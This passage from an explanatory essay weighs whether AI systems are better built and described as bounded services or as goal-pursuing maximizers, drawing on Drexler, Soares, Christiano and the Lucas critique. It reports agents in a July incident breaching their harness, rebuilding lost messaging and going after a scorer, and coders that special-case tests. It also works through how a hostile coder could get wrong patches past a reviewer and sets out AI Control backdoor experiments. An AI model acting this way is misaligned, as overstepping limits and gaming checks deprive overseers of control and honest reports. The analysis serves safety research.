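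The *design claim* is that a system built without a single overall objective is safer than one built to pursue such an objective. The *description claim* is that people handle a system more safely if they don't describe it as pursuing a single overall objective. A description changes what developers build, which tests they run and what they guard against, but it can't change what an agent does unless someone puts it into the agent's prompt or training data. The table shows how one claim can be true when the other is false.

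| | Developer describes a maximizer | Developer describes a series of steps |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues one objective | Looks for the next route before blocking the first | Blocks one route and is surprised by the next |
| The system has no overall objective | Pays for guards against plans that nothing in the system makes | Repairs the faulty test or hand-off |

### Services instead of agents

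The best-known case for the design claim is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler observes that researchers used to picture advanced AI as a rational agent because human decision makers were the only model they had. Actual AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks, which he calls services. A translation system, for example, would translate better if it knew more history, chemistry and psychology, but it could know more than any person without having preferences about the future of the world.

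Developers could automate one task after another this way, including the tasks that make up AI research. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services". It would be as general as a single all-purpose agent, because it would include the service of developing new services. In workshop slides, Drexler (2019) contrasts an agent, which has a global utility function and seeks resources and autonomy by default, with a service, which has an objective for its task and aims to complete it. He labels the services model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he is making both the design claim and the description claim.

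The model allows for agents. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) counts self-driving cars as agents that provide a service with bounded time and resources. He expects people to keep making the larger decisions. For example, a military commander would ask a planning system for several options that balance effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion differently, and then choose one.

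A task can be bounded in scope and time without limiting the means an agent uses during the run. Suppose the repair system's coder assigns utility 1 to passing the checks and 0 to failing them, and nothing else matters to it. It passes 95% of the time by editing the code, and 97% of the time if it first gains write access to the server that runs the tests. A utility maximizer will take the access, even though its task is small and ends today, unless doing so carries a utility penalty of more than 0.02. The bounded task does remove the motive to collect resources for later, since access that is useful only after the run has no value to this coder.

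The agents in the July 2026 incident also had bounded tasks, but they had no effective bound on where they could act. Only the harness and the network could supply that bound. Drexler's report lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior as a topic for further study.

### Selection for usefulness

Drexler later gave a reason to expect services by default. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that animals protect themselves because evolution selects whole organisms, so every ability an organism has exists because it once helped survival or reproduction. Developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well the resulting model performs its tasks, not by whether a particular system keeps running. The result is what Drexler calls responsive agency, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or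 a role. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, so it doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

The essay's title overstates its argument. Drexler says goal-seeking can still arise from training by reward in an environment, imitation of the goal-seeking people in the training text, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and commercial pressure. He calls this contingent agency and thinks it is easier to correct than a built-in drive. In January 2026 he revised the essay as *The Resource Frame* and added that he doesn't claim AI systems can't behave in goal-directed ways. He thinks the main danger is systems that become very good at pleasing people, as social media algorithms did when companies optimized them for engagement.

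OpenAI's finding that training had reinforced improvised messaging among its agents fits this account, since the behavior did not require a survival instinct. But the finding also shows that calling such behavior "contingent" is little reassurance, because developers ordinarily make agents good at their work by training them with rewards on long tasks and using harnesses that keep the goal in view.

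*The Resource Frame* also argues that the burden of proof is unequal. Someone who claims that capable AI inevitably becomes dangerous has to show this for every design, while an opponent needs only one design that stays under control. That is a fair answer to the claim of inevitability, but a regulator also has to consider whether developers will choose the safe design, since one careless developer with a dangerous design can be enough for a disaster.

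In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a language model can't really deceive anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. A moth with misleading wing markings is different, because its genes spread more when the markings work. The distinction affects how far a behavior will generalize, since a pattern copied from human text may appear in one context and vanish in another. It matters less to a developer who has just read a false test report, and Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

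### Goals in plain text

A second argument is that a system can be made safer by giving it a goal that people can read. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as a language model with files of sentences that work as its beliefs, desires and plans. In their main example, a simulated town called Smallville, one agent starts the day with the goal of running for local office and spends it winning over the neighbors. An observer can predict this from what the agent "wants" and "believes". Drexler would have people stop describing AI as a goal-pursuing creature, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a system is safer when that kind of description works.

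"Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" predicts that language agents will avoid three problems of older systems. The first is a badly chosen reward. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can be told to stack the brick. The second is learning the wrong goal from a good reward, as when a system trained to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys where they were plentiful. The third is that it is hard to tell why a neural network acts as it does, whereas people can read a language agent's plan.

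To show how much this could matter, they start from estimates by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Each estimate assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists and that the statements above it in the table are true.

| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder than building AGI that often does | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
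| Some AGI meets inputs that make it seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The drop from 10% to 0.05% follows entirely from the factors they chose, which divide the product by 10, by 2 and by 10 again, or by 200 in total. They offer the figures as an illustration, and the figures are not evidence that the factors are right.

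Later systems have weakened some of the premises. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that a model with its own goals would struggle to pursue them inside a language agent, because nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent and it would have to store any long-term plan in readable memory. But Codex's prompt tells the model which tools it has and where its commands will run. Readable memory helps only if someone reads it, and in July nobody did so in real time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring the models' reasoning would have raised the alarm before the breach, which supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view that readable reasoning is valuable.

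The text also has to reflect what influences the model's choices. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which a hint in the prompt swayed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but the reasons the models gave didn't mention the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not much worried, because GPT-4 didn't do this when they tried it and because an agent would not get biased prompts. But a reviewer that reads the coder's own defense of a patch does get a biased prompt. In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, too, the probabilities that models stated were not the beliefs behind their choices.

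Training has changed the most. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrasted language agents with systems trained by reward, and warned that investment would shift to reward-trained systems if they performed better. Developers have since combined the two by rewarding language models for using tools successfully. A coding agent asked in plain English to fix the shop's dates may still special-case one date if it was trained on passing tests, which is the same kind of failure as the flipped Lego brick.

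In the discussion of an online version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, a reader asked whether oversight would be too slow to compete and how well the underlying model would withstand attack. Another critic, Yum, argued that well-aligned agents are also more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini answered that the paper's claim covered only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system.

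### Ability at long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the main argument against the design claim in 2023. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody could list beforehand. A system that switched targets at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if one spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples, people would have reason to talk as if it did.

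Soares adds that a system's target may not be the one its developers trained it for. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented contraception. A system that has an unintended target and is good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the argument uses "want" in two senses. If a system wants X only in the sense that it finds good ways to do X when prompted, then a different prompt gives it a different want. Arguments about catastrophe depend on a want that people can neither change nor test. Chess programs illustrate the difference, since they steer the board toward checkmate against any defense but do nothing to stop an opponent from tipping it over.

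Others in the same discussion pointed out that a model with no lasting goal can be part of a system that persistently pursues X, if a harness keeps asking the model for the next step toward X. That describes a composite agent well. Replacing the prompt still redirects the system, provided the system can't prevent the replacement.

The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent that can work around accidental obstacles will also work around obstacles that people put there on purpose. A developer can test this on the repair system. In some runs a tool crashes, and in others the agent receives a message that an administrator has withdrawn permission to use the tool. If the agent works around both equally often, Soares's worry applies to it. If it works around nine crashes in ten but stops at nearly every withdrawal, it has the ability without the worrying kind of wanting, at least under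 those conditions.

The evidence is mixed. In July, agents replaced the message board they had lost, and some put the group's aims before their assigned tasks, which went beyond what any prompt asked. But Zhou and Ackerman found that models in a writing contest wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, so there is little sign that a model carries one goal from task to task. The July behavior is more relevant to long runs with tools, and the writing contest is more relevant to whether models have a fixed hidden goal.

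### The pressure to build agents

Developers may prefer agents even if services can do everything agents can, an objection Alexander (2019) raises against Drexler in *Book Review*. A service that only proposes plans for a person to approve is less effective than an agent that also acts on them, which creates pressure to build the agent. He also asks whether thinking can stay separate from agency, since people learn by choosing what to look at and which books to read. A training process that resembles evolution might produce agents more easily than services.

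Drexler answers that machines will take over carrying out plans, where speed matters. Quality matters more in choosing a strategy, and a system that can make an excellent decision can equally well suggest excellent options to senior decision makers, who will want to keep their authority. Critics reply that this fits an army or a large company better than a person who wants an AI to earn money with as little supervision as possible.

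Both have been partly right so far. Developers compete over how long an agent can work alone, and software agents now edit, test and retry without approval at each step, but people still choose most of the projects. Drexler can call these agents services, since each has a bounded task, but the label is then little evidence of safety. A developer has to check whether the code enforces the bounds on time, access and spending.

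### What a forecast loses without goals

The description claim faces a different objection. Drexler later applied the services model to language models in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, which recommends understanding combinations of AI systems through their structures, relationships, development processes and services. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of AI drives and motives as "useful and predictive". Boudry objects that the group treats such talk as the only way to make sense of AI behavior. The process models and control loops already described are other ways, but talk of drives and motives is hard to replace for one kind of forecast.

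Economists have also faced this problem. The large statistical models that governments used to forecast the effects of their policies assumed that relations measured in past data would hold under a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that these relations come from people's decisions, which change when the policy changes.

A simplified version of one of his examples concerns inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected:

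unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years inflation varies at random around 2%, so people expect 2%. Unemployment is 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. A government that trusts this pattern sets inflation permanently at 4%, expecting 4% unemployment. People soon expect 4% inflation, so inflation no longer exceeds what they expect, and unemployment returns to 5%. The old relation accurately described the earlier years but gave the wrong prediction for the new policy. Lucas wanted forecasts based on what stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and what technology allows.

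The repair system's measured rates are relations of the same kind. A process model estimated before the ban on special cases treats the coder's habits as fixed, just as the old models treated people's expectations as fixed. But Lucas was writing about people who know the policy and plan for years, whereas the coder's goal, if it has one, lasts for one run.

That difference limits the problem without removing it. Suppose the harness checks for special cases only after the reviewer approves a patch, and the coder learns of the ban only when it breaks it. With the earlier figures, about 7% of runs (0.025 / 0.35) ever trigger the ban. The other 93% go as they would have without it, and they include the 7.1% of all runs that end in another kind of wrong patch. If every run that triggers the ban goes on to a correct fix, the total share of runs that end in a wrong patch is 7.1%. If every one goes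 on to another wrong patch, the total is 14.3%, the same as without the ban. The total must lie between these figures, and it is 7.7% if the coder keeps its habits.

Writing the ban into the coder's prompt removes this guarantee, because every run can then adapt from the first round. Adaptation can also persist after a run ends, even if no goal does.

| Where the system adapts | What carries the change | What a forecaster needs to know |
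|---|---|---|
| Within one run | The model's context | What the agent is trying to achieve in that run |
| From one run to the next | Stored fixes and notes | Which results the harness saves |
| Between runs at the same time | Messages | Who can read whose messages |
| From one model version to the next | Training | What the training rewards |

Only the first row requires the agent to have a goal. In the last row, nothing in any single run needs a goal, yet the next version may get around the ban more often because training favored the runs that did. Lucas's point applies wherever something in or around the system adapts, but not to a single model call that receives the same input under the old rule and the new one.

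Unlike governments, developers can also test a new rule by running the system under it and measuring the results. When such a trial is cheap and harmless, they lose little by not modeling the system's goals. They lose the most when a change can't be tested safely, such as giving an agent access to live customer accounts, or when the system adapts through training, which a trial of the current version can't reveal.

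### Utility functions can fail in the same way

Defenders of the other frameworks can rightly object that a utility function chosen after the fact fits any behavior and so forecasts nothing. Lucas's remedy works only because economists restrict what people are assumed to want, for example to consumption and free time. Someone forecasting the repair system likewise has to list a few candidate goals for the coder before the change, such as passing tests, producing working code, or ending the run quickly.

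A utility function may hold only under the conditions in which it was measured. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities, which were called "preferences", predicted further forced choices but not effort in the writing contest.

Past records may also not show which candidate goal is right. On tasks with thorough tests, a coder that aims to pass tests and one that aims to write working code produce the same patches. Their patches differ only where the tests are weak. Until the coder has been observed on tasks with weak tests, a forecast should give a range of outcomes, one for each candidate goal that fits the record. For safety, the worst outcome in that range matters most.

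### The maximizer as a stress test

A developer can therefore use process models and the other frameworks to estimate how often and where the system fails, and model it as a utility maximizer to assess how badly the controls could fail if it were trying to defeat them. Researchers at Redwood Research did something similar in *AI Control* (2023). They had a strong model try to slip backdoors into code, and used a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human checks to try to catch them.

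To apply the procedure to the repair system, the developer starts with the actions the harness allows, such as editing code and writing an explanation to the reviewer. The developer then picks a target, such as getting a wrong patch approved, and works out which of them serve it best. If the answer is unacceptable, the developer removes an action or adds a check and starts again.

The method can reverse a recommendation based on a process model. In the Markov chain, cutting the limit from 20 rounds to three has no benefit and lowers the share of correct fixes from 86% to 62%. But suppose the coder is hostile and submits only wrong patches that pass the tests. If every patch that the reviewer sends back is wrong, the earlier figures imply that the reviewer approves one wrong patch in four. The chance that at least one wrong patch gets through is then 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, over 20 independent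 reviews and 58% over three, so the shorter limit is safer against this coder.

Those 24 percentage points of fixes are lost to protect against a coder that may not exist, and 58% is still poor protection. Requiring a person's approval before installation would probably be a better trade-off. The stress test revealed a weakness in repeated review, but it didn't measure how likely a coder is to exploit it, so we can't use the test to decide how many fixes are worth losing for a remedy.

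The result also depends on how capable the developer assumes the maximizer to be. An opponent with unlimited ability would defeat every control, so assuming one does not help the developer choose between controls. Testers therefore have to base the assumed ability on what the model has done when asked to break the controls, and add a margin in case they failed to draw out its best attempt.

Modeling a system as a utility maximizer can also misdirect attention. *The Resource Frame* warns that picturing AI as a creature with drives sends safety work to the wrong places. The failures that Cemri and colleagues catalogued support this concern, since they came mostly from unclear instructions and poor hand-offs. Developers who treat every component as an enemy may also give up useful checks. Drexler thinks capable AI can help supervise other AI, and he rejects the assumption that all such systems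 would collude. About 700 agents did cooperate in July, but almost all ran on the same model, so the case is a poor test of whether different models can check one another. A stress test can cover both possibilities if the developer models the coder and reviewer first as one maximizer and then as two with separate targets.

The test misleads when the developer gets the target wrong. Someone who assumed in July that the agents wanted the benchmark's answers would have guarded the answers, while the agents were mainly interested in the scorer. Running the test with several targets reduces this risk. The test also misses harm that serves no target. A coder intent on passing tests has no reason to delete the shop's customer records, but a confused one might delete them while clearing disk space. To catch this, the developer would have to start from the loss of the records, as in a hazard analysis,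 and ask which permitted action could cause it.
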